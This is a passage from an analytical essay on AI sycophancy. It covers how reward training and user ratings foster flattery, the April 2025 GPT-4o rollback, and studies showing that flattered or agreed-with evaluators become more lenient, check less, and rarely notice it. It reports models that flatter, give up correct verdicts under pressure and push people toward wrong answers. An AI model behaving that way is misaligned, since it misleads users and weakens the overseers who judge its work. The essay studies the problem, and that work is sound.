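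The same reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found something similar with the reward model for Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of several answers, the selected answers agreed with users' mistaken suggestions less often. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback on users' work became more sycophantic.

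A developer could also use this mathematics to correct the problem, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop such answers from becoming more common. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep flattery at 10%. But the developer would need a reliable automatic way to tell when a belief is false and when an answer endorses it, and the model could learn to exploit any mistakes in that detection.

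Who does the rating may also matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, since someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judged replies in their own conversations, clearly favoured agreement, while the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, who judged answers to other people's questions, did not. That fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the questions and answers differed too. The transport office's reviewer would be in the voters' position if she rated replies to her own remarks.

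### What happens in real training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on user approval, measured by the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, varying the weight of this reward while keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety fixed. They tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

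| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When the reward was weighted most heavily, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished talking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one, and training reinforced those replies. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

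The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that a developer can raise approval ratings substantially while another measure of quality falls. Ratings rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where the chatbot's manner matters most. The experiment isn't direct evidence about sycophancy, because it did not measure agreement with users.

Training on an AI judge's scores can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed written rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for a rubric about agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite.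 The models trained to show the value had the higher rate for all 20 values, but the researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. For 20 values picked at random, those models had the higher rate for some values and the lower rate for others.

The strongest evidence against blaming human ratings for sycophancy comes from models whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such families: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Each starts as a base model trained only to predict text, then learns from example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and then from preferences between answers. The table shows the average scores across the three families, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

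| Test | Base model | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates or spares the user in personal matters | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Ratings can't easily explain the largest later rise, which came in OLMo 3 after a further training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Its rate of siding with the user's opinion went from 81.8% to 93.5%.

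Yang and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy, so developers should also look for it in the example conversations. This seems right for these three recipes. But the models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and preference training could still matter a great deal for a company that optimizes harder or uses a different signal. The theory predicts this dependence, because the same 0.2 advantage can leave flattery almost unchanged or make it the usual reply.

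### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of such a failure in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, the company could see that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

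In the shorter of its two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to the longer account, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

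This explanation fits the theory well. A modest preference for agreement may do little harm while a stronger reward opposes it, but it can become the stronger influence when a developer changes the weights. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

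The company's tests missed the problem for a related reason. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the new version. But if the model had learned to please people who click thumbs-up, it would get more of those clicks whether or not its replies had become more honest or useful.

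Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, a risk the company had discussed before. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. Testers' concerns could now stop a release even when user ratings were good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

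In its first account, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with flattery that people tire of or advice they come to regret. It would help less with false beliefs that users never recognize as false, since Claude users who had apparently adopted such beliefs still gave their conversations more thumbs-up than average.

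## How a shifted rating becomes a wrong oversight verdict

OpenAI decided to release the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users had rated it well. That decision was an oversight verdict, and a single evaluator can make a similar mistake, but only when the work is so close to the pass mark that a higher score changes her verdict.

Suppose the transport office accepts any report that scores at least 4. Without flattery, scores would average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 6.7% of reports would score below 4. If flattery adds 0.3 points to every score, only 3.6% would. About three reports in a hundred would then be accepted instead of rejected, which is nearly half of the original rejections.

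Flattery and agreement could change a verdict in three ways. The evaluator may have to be more suspicious than before to fail the work, she may check it less thoroughly, or the model may confirm a verdict she was already leaning toward. These can happen together, but they produce different errors.

No published experiment seems to have had appointed evaluators judge the work of an AI that flatters them. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who use AI advice or check AI answers, and of professionals who judge other people.

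### Needing more suspicion to fail the work

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight published in 2026, treats monitoring an AI system as this kind of task. The theory distinguishes between an evaluator's sensitivity, which is how well she tells bad work from good, and her criterion, which is how much suspicion she needs before she calls work bad.

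Let H be the share of bad reports she fails and F the share of good reports she wrongly fails. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When c is 0, the criterion lies midway between how suspicious good and bad reports typically look to her. A higher c means she needs more suspicion to fail a report.

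The table compares an evaluator whose sensitivity is 1.5 and whose criterion is midway with two altered versions of her. One needs 0.3 more suspicion to fail a report. The other checks less, which reduces her sensitivity to 1.0, but she fails the same share of good reports as the original. The last two columns assume each evaluator reviews 1,000 reports, of which 200 are bad. All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them in flattered evaluators.

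| Evaluator | Bad reports she catches | Good reports she fails | Bad reports she accepts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 77% | 23% | 45 | 77% |
| Needs more suspicion | 67% | 15% | 65 | 82% |
| Checks less | 60% | 23% | 80 | 74% |

The more lenient evaluator accepts 20 more bad reports, but she gives more correct verdicts overall because most reports are good and she now rejects fewer good ones. If her office tracked only her accuracy, flattery would seem to have improved her judgment.

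Leniency can be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and finds that a general tendency to accept it improves their accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are. But sending back a good report and accepting a bad one lower accuracy equally. If the reports were about whether a system was safe, accepting a bad one would usually be much worse.

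The reviewer may not notice that she has become more lenient, because the same shift would be reasonable if her beliefs or priorities had changed. With a sensitivity of 1.5, she should raise the criterion by 0.3 if the odds that a report is good rise by a factor of exp(1.5 × 0.3), or about 1.57, as they would if she came to think that 61% of reports were good instead of 50%. The same increase would be right if failing a good report came to seem 57% worse to her, relative to accepting a bad one. Agreement could plausibly change her expectations, and liking the system could make a rejection feel unfair.

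Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found shifts of about this size when people received AI advice. In their study, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered how much evidence people needed to say the theme was present by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on how the system presented them. The recommendations did not reliably change people's sensitivity or overall accuracy.

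The experiment shows that an AI can shift people's criterion by 0.2 or 0.3 without a noticeable change in their accuracy. The AI's recommendations didn't flatter anyone, so the experiment can't show that flattery has the same effect.

### Checking less

A reviewer who has just heard that she reads more carefully than most may decide she has read enough. If she stops before she thinks of the winter months, the report will look sound to her however strict she is. In the example, checking less lets through more bad reports than leniency does, without reducing the number of good reports she fails.

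People take shortcuts when checking AI work even without flattery. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research on experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. If an AI model praises an evaluator for her thoroughness, she could have one more reason to take such a shortcut.

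More time may not help a rater who mostly notices evidence that the work is right. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants gave their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their confidence. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

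After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group of 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But their final accuracy was only 73% to 74%, about what they would have achieved by copying the model. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check the model's answer, but the list did not improve their accuracy.

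Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. With such a small group, this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores.

In a separate experiment, 192 people discussed four questions of this kind with GPT-3.5. Afterwards, they answered correctly 71% of the time, while the model's own answers were correct 75% of the time. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did no better than the other half overall, but was more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

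These participants were closer to appointed evaluators than most chatbot users are, because their task was to find out whether a fallible model was right. However, their bias came from believing the model, not from flattery or the model's agreement with them. The effect could be at least as strong when an evaluator already shares the model's opinion, because she then has two reasons to expect her research to confirm it.

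### Confirming a verdict she has half reached

Suppose the reviewer accepts a report only when she is at least 80% sure it is sound. She is 70% sure of one report, so she should keep checking. She tells the system what she thinks, and it agrees. If she overrates its agreement, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, she becomes 87.5% sure and accepts the report. If she had known how readily the system agrees, she would have been only about 71% sure and would have kept checking.

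Her standard is still 80%, and she may have read every page. Her mistake is treating the system's reply as evidence. The reply is most likely to change her verdict when she is just short of 80%, which is also when she is most likely to ask for a second opinion.

The system could also withdraw a good objection when she questions it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. When the user then asked "Are you sure?" and told the model to reconsider, the models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts. When the user instead asserted the opposite of the model's verdict, the models gave up a correct verdict in 13% to 27.5% of all trials. Jittham warns that oversight that relies on repeated human feedback could therefore make a system's answers worse.

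These figures are inconsistent, so they are only a rough guide. On average, the models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points. The models, which include o3 and GPT-4.1, are also old, and Huang and Zhang found that some newer ones hardly yield to this sort of pressure.

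A withdrawn objection could mislead the reviewer more than one the system never raised. If the system mentions the winter months and then drops the point when she asks whether it is sure, she may think it considered the problem and ruled it out.

Flattery might also help a system talk a rater out of her own objection, for example by telling her that she has a sharp eye but that the comparison is fair. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually an AI, had instructions to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong.

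Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When people initially disagreed with an AI adviser, the odds that it persuaded them were 1.55 times as high when the conversation contained flattery. If 70% of people were persuaded without flattery, this would correspond to about 78% with it. The odds ratio was 1.83 after adjusting for the other tactics, and 2.49 for flattery in the adviser's first message.

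This doesn't prove that flattery persuaded them, because it wasn't randomly assigned. A model may have complimented people who already seemed likely to agree with it, although the analysis looked only at its first message, which makes this less likely. Flattery certainly wasn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and 83% of the time people still gave the answer GPT-5 argued for.

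### Why more evaluators may not help

Organisations often have several people judge the same work so that their individual mistakes cancel out. This doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Suppose the work lies a distance g below the pass mark, flattery raises every rating by b, and each rating also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the mean of n ratings reaches the pass mark is

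Φ(√n × (b − g)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. The table shows the results for work that lies 0.2 below the pass mark and should therefore fail.

| | One evaluator | Mean of 9 | Mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 42% pass | 27% pass | 2% pass |
| Flattery raises every rating by 0.3 | 54% pass | 62% pass | 84% pass |

A larger panel is more likely to reach the right verdict if its evaluators haven't been flattered. But here flattery raises the average rating to 0.1 above the pass mark, so adding evaluators makes the wrong verdict more likely. This happens whenever flattery raises ratings by more than the work falls short of the mark. If the work were 0.5 below the mark, nine flattered evaluators would pass it 27% of the time, compared with 42% for a single one, so adding evaluators would still help.

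The number of raters the system has flattered also matters. If it had flattered only three of the nine, the average rating would rise by 0.1, and the panel would have a 38% chance of passing the work that is 0.2 below the mark.

The freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers may have made the same errors in this way. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for the ten people who worked without AI. One would expect such similar scores if most of the freelancers repeated the model's mistakes, which averaging their answers would not correct.

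Agreement could affect a panel differently from praise, because it can push evaluators in opposite directions. Suppose one reviewer is 70% sure that the report is sound and another is 70% sure that it isn't. Both consult the same system, and it agrees with each of them. If both overrate its agreement as before, each becomes 87.5% sure of her own view.

The reviewers' average opinion is the same as before, so the panel's average score may not change. But each reviewer now thinks a second opinion supports her, and she may be less willing to listen when her colleague brings up the winter months. If their manager sides with whoever is more confident, the system's replies have made confidence a worse guide to who is right.

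Models often agree with both sides in personal disputes. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 conflicts from Reddit, each described once from each side, and required a one-word verdict on whether the narrator was at fault. They tested the models through both the consumer apps and the interface that developers and researchers usually use. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

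| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models were about twice as likely to clear both sides in the app as through the developer interface, while DeepSeek's was about half as likely. Most published tests use the developer interface, so their results may not apply to the system an evaluator uses in her browser. The experiment covered only personal conflicts, and models may be more consistent when judging a report whose flaws they can point to.

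However, consulting a chatbot doesn't have to increase disagreement between evaluators. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

When reviewers consult the system together, they may be least likely to hear an objection from it if they have already agreed on the wrong verdict. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the more capable models it tested resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group. One model even held its position more strongly when a single ally broke the consensus against it.

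### Interviewers, managers and auditors

Flattery correlates modestly with the ratings that interviewers and managers give, but these correlations don't show how often flattery changed who got a job or a promotion.

Auditors come closer to giving oversight verdicts. They examine a company's accounts and propose adjustments where they think the figures are wrong. The company's managers may want those adjustments to be small so that profits look higher.

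In *The Effects of Ingratiation and Client Incentive on Auditor Judgment*, Robertson (2010) found that auditors were more likely to comply with an ingratiating client's request when the client had little incentive to influence them than when the incentive was strong. The auditors apparently took the client's motive into account. Since an AI system has no obvious motive, evaluators might treat it more like the client with little to gain.

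Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015), in *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust*, looked at auditors' trust in a client's manager and the adjustments they proposed. When the manager first conceded one adjustment, auditors trusted him more and proposed smaller adjustments in total. Ingratiation raised their trust slightly further if the manager had also conceded. But auditors were no more likely to propose adjustments small enough for the conceding manager to meet analysts' profit forecasts.

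The auditors' trust and their proposed figures both shifted in the manager's favour, but not far enough to give him the result he would have wanted. The concession had a clearer effect than the flattery. An AI system that admits a small fault in its report might likewise gain more trust than one that compliments the reviewer, and the reviewer would have more trouble recognising the admission as an attempt to win approval.

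Messier and colleagues studied relatively junior auditors, who may be easier to influence than senior ones. Auditors also seem to resist influence when it becomes too obvious. Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma client satisfaction turns a discerning mind to mush* describes research in which auditors proposed smaller adjustments when a client pressed them openly, but larger ones when the pressure seemed intense enough to threaten their image of themselves as independent professionals. Flattery differs from pressure, though, and complimenting an auditor on her independence would support that image instead of threatening it.

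### Reasons to expect a small effect

Clear criteria should leave less room for flattery. If a rater uses a checklist to record whether the report corrected for the season, a compliment can't change a "no" to a "yes". Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that errors were hard to hide under such conditions. They had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations against explicit requirements, such as a limited budget. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence was always visible.

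The models rejected 99% to 100% of the wrong recommendations, even when a recommendation came with a false claim that its author had verified the requirement it broke. Detailed accounts of checking made some models reject more of the correct recommendations. The most affected model rejected 58% of them with no such account and 96% with a very detailed one.

The auditors in this experiment were AI models, and people might react differently to the same claims. The tasks were also easier in one important respect than checking the transport report, whose flaw is a missing comparison that no sentence in the report reveals by contradicting the conclusion. A checklist would help an auditor find that flaw only if its author had thought to include seasonal differences.

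Clear criteria don't seem to remove the effect among human interviewers either. In structured interviews, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers in a set way. Peck and Levashina cite an analysis in which flattery and similar tactics still correlated at 0.13 with ratings from these interviews, which is less than 2% of the variation in ratings. They found a slightly higher correlation of 0.17 for interviews in general, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so structure may not explain the difference.

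Flattery should matter little when an answer is checkable, if somebody checks it and the evaluator learns the result. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, people had several conversations with an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. The AI succeeded in 21% of final conversations with people who had seen the correct answer after each conversation and 48% with people who hadn't, even though the questions were just as checkable.

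The freelancers' questions also had correct answers, yet people still came away more confident in the model's mistakes after 20 minutes of research. A transport office may not learn for years, if ever, whether a ticketing scheme reduced delays. Its reviewers would then have little chance of discovering that the system had been agreeing with their errors.

Evaluators with no personal stake should also have less reason to welcome flattery. The rating experiments partly support this, because agreement raised scores most clearly when people discussed their own conflicts and convictions. But the freelancers had no obvious reason to want GPT-4 to be right, and the bonus gave some of them a reason to find its mistakes. Evaluators with no personal stake may be less inclined to want a model's agreement but still believe it when they get it.

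The interview studies also suggest that stake isn't the only factor. Flattery seemed to be more closely related to interviewers' ratings than to observers' ratings, even though an interviewer and an observer from the same company usually have a similar stake in hiring a good candidate. A reviewer who questions an AI system about its report is in the interviewer's position.

Finally, professional training might protect appointed evaluators. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their result doesn't establish this. The participants were ordinary people who varied in their knowledge of word puzzles, and those who knew more could have the same criterion on average even if AI advice moved it by a different amount.

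Interviewers don't seem to be immune even when a real job is at stake, but knowing the subject seems to help when it gives an evaluator a firm and correct opinion. Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. An experienced analyst who is sure that a winter quarter can't be compared with a spring one would therefore be harder to persuade than a reviewer with a vague doubt, but 60% is still high.

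## Whether evaluators notice the effect in themselves

An evaluator who knew that a compliment had raised her score could lower it again. Suppose a reviewer at a transport office gives a response a 6 instead of a 5 because it praised her careful reading. To correct the score, she would have to know that AI systems flatter people, recognise the praise as flattery, realise that it had changed her score, and work out that it had added one point.

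People who know that AI models flatter users don't always notice when it happens to them, or recognize its effect when they do. Someone can complain about flattering chatbots and still find their own chatbot's praise well judged, or laugh at a compliment and feel sure it had no effect. In a 1994 review of research on biased judgment, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote that to correct a bias, people have to be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgment to adjust it.

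Most experiments on AI flattery have tested only whether people recognise it. None seems to have compared raters' own estimates of how much flattery changed their scores with the actual change.

### Reading other people's conversations

Onlookers can tell a flattering chatbot from a challenging one when they fill out a questionnaire about it. In the second sample that Rehani and colleagues used to develop the Social Sycophancy Scale, the sycophancy scores of the two kinds of chatbot differed by d = 2.32. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen flattering chatbot would score higher than a randomly chosen challenging one about 95% of the time. In the third sample, the difference was d = 1.57, which corresponds to about 87%.

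Readers in the third sample saw less of a difference in conversations about personal problems (0.86 points on the five-point scale) than in conversations about moral questions (1.17 points). This was mainly because they gave the challenging chatbots higher sycophancy scores when the topic was personal, which may be because sympathy for someone with a problem looks like agreement.

These readers knew what to look for because the questionnaire listed statements such as "showed excessive flattery". The flattery was also easier to spot than an ordinary chatbot's, because these chatbots had instructions either to flatter or to challenge, and an ordinary chatbot is somewhere in between. The results show that people can recognise blatant flattery when asked about it, but they don't show that a colleague skimming the reviewer's conversation would notice anything.

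Some people notice sycophancy without being asked about it in a questionnaire. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and found that users had invented tests for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Others pretended to be somebody else, gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or asked a question in several ways to see whether the answer changed.

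These tests are sensible, and researchers also ask the same question with different framing. But several of the tests work only if the user already knows the answer. The person with the start-up could tell that the support was worthless because the ideas were deliberately bad. The transport office's reviewer can't do this with the bus report because she is reading it to find out whether its method is good.

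The posts also can't show how common such vigilance is, because Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for terms related to sycophancy, which was bound to over-represent people who had noticed it.

The users were not necessarily right either. Some took routine closing offers ("Would you like me to...") as a sign of people-pleasing. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy came out in late April. This user may have meant an earlier April version, but it is hard to track a model's behaviour from memory.

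### Recognising it in one's own conversation

People seem worse at recognising flattery aimed at themselves. In a preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote reflections on an AI that had either taken their side in a dispute or blamed them. GPT-4o checked each reflection for any mention that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. Such mentions appeared in 7% of reflections on the agreeable model and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

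Neither model was objective, since one was instructed to justify the user's behaviour and the other to condemn it. The result suggests that a model looked no less objective when it took the user's side than when it took the other side. This is weak evidence, because it counts only people who happened to mention objectivity. The other 92% or so may have had an opinion and not written it down.

In the 801-person experiment in their published article, Cheng and colleagues found that a reply clearing participants of blame had more effect on those who thought its source was objective, making them surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. But participants rated the source's objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called the source objective because the reply had already convinced them.

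In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues asked people directly about chatbot bias. People saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first experiment, and the second used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

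The agreeable chatbots had presented one-sided facts, but people didn't see this as bias. If an office asked its reviewers to score AI systems for bias, the scores might mostly reflect which systems had contradicted the reviewers.

The clearest test involved a task with right and wrong answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning to repair two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each program, for 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody told them that the chatbots behaved differently.

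Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model first identified the mistaken beliefs behind a student's question and passed them on. One chatbot had instructions to go along with these beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. They still rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment.

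Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots.

| What students noticed | Number |
|---|---|
| A difference related to sycophancy, such as more agreement or fewer alternatives | 7 |
| Some other difference, such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation | 5 |
| No difference | 12 |

Bo and colleagues report that 17 of the 24 students (71%), those in the last two rows of the table, did not detect the sycophancy, though only 12 saw no difference at all. Because the sample is so small, the share of students who would recognise sycophancy under these conditions could be from about 15% to 49%.

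The students partly noticed that things had gone better with the corrective chatbot. They rated it higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they thought their program had improved more and that they had been more engaged. But they didn't rate it as more helpful or reliable, and some blamed themselves for what had gone worse with the sycophantic chatbot. One thought they had done worse because their questions were uninformed. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

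General knowledge of flattery may also do little to help people notice it. In the interviews, twelve students said that they had seen chatbots outside the experiment contradict themselves to agree with the user. Only four of them were among the seven who recognised it in the experiment. One of the other eight, the student who had blamed their own questions, said that agreement made them take a chatbot's answers "with a grain of salt" and that they would rather it were rude. The interviewers had raised the subject of overly agreeable chatbots, so some of the twelve may not have given it much thought before.

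Even the seven who saw a difference did not say whether it had affected their work.

Neither experience with chatbots nor knowledge of the subject predicted who would notice. But experience did seem to limit the damage. Among students who seldom used chatbots, the sycophantic chatbot made beliefs about the program less accurate by about 22 points, on a scale from −100 to 100 that takes account of confidence. Among frequent users, the estimated loss was only about 4 points. Perhaps frequent users have habits that protect them even when they don't notice the sycophancy. Two of the students said they always ask for alternatives or for the drawbacks of their ideas. The estimate comes from very few people, though, and needs to be repeated with more.

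Several things could explain why the onlookers did better than the students. Onlookers may see what recipients miss, as Vonk's account of flattery between people would predict. The chatbots also differed: Bo and colleagues' mainly agreed, while many of those used to develop the scale also flattered openly. In addition, only the onlookers had a list of things to look for.

### Why people exempt themselves

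The bias blind spot is the tendency to see a bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described various common biases to participants, who rated how prone they and others, such as the average American, were to each. Participants generally rated themselves as less biased than others.

In another of their studies, participants rated themselves on desirable and undesirable traits, and most rated themselves more favorably than they rated their peers. After reading that people commonly overrate themselves this way, most still said their ratings had been accurate or even too modest. Telling people about a bias therefore isn't enough to make them see it in themselves.

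One reason may be that people check themselves and others differently. To decide whether a colleague has fallen for flattery, the reviewer would note that the system praised him and he gave it a 6. To decide whether she has fallen for it, she would look at her own thoughts and find reasons for her score, such as a clear report, tidy tables and a sensible method. Those reasons could all be true, but she couldn't tell how much more generously she had weighed them after the compliment, because she doesn't have the score she would have given without it.

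Media researchers have found a similar pattern, called the third-person effect. People expect a message, such as an advertisement or a news report, to influence others more than it influences them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this is one reason a general warning about sycophancy might fail. People could accept that chatbots mislead users by agreeing with them without believing that it happens to them.

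Some Reddit users described effects on other people. One complained that GPT-4o had convinced people they were the next genius, and worried about what this would do to students. Others described effects on themselves. A user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics without question and left them trapped in their worries.

The best-known example among professionals comes from medicine, where drug companies have long given doctors small gifts such as meals and pens. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed trainee doctors about such promotion. Of those who answered, 61% said it did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

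Any one of these doctors could have been right about both themselves and other doctors, but the group as a whole couldn't be, because they were each other's colleagues. The survey alone doesn't show whether they thought too well of themselves or too badly of other doctors. DeJong and colleagues (2016) later found that doctors who had received even one meal from a drug's maker prescribed that drug more often. This correlation doesn't prove that the meals changed prescribing, since companies may invite doctors who already favour their products, but it suggests that the 61% is too high.

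Like appointed evaluators, doctors choosing a drug have training and a duty to judge on the merits, and someone with an interest in the outcome is being nice to them. A drug company's motive is much plainer than an AI system's, so if even doctors underestimate the influence of a salesperson's lunch, a reviewer could well underestimate that of a friendly chatbot.

Flattery may even make people less likely to notice its effect on them. Rathje and colleagues found that talking to agreeable chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Believing that one is harder to fool than other people is a similar belief, but the published summary doesn't mention a test of it.

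### What warnings change

If people don't notice flattery on their own, a developer or an employer could tell them about it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the largest direct test of this, a warning-label experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side.

A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on anything. The table shows the effects (d) of the two warnings about sycophancy on people's answers, compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. One of the warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

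| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Same warning, with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | No reliable change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No reliable change | No reliable change |
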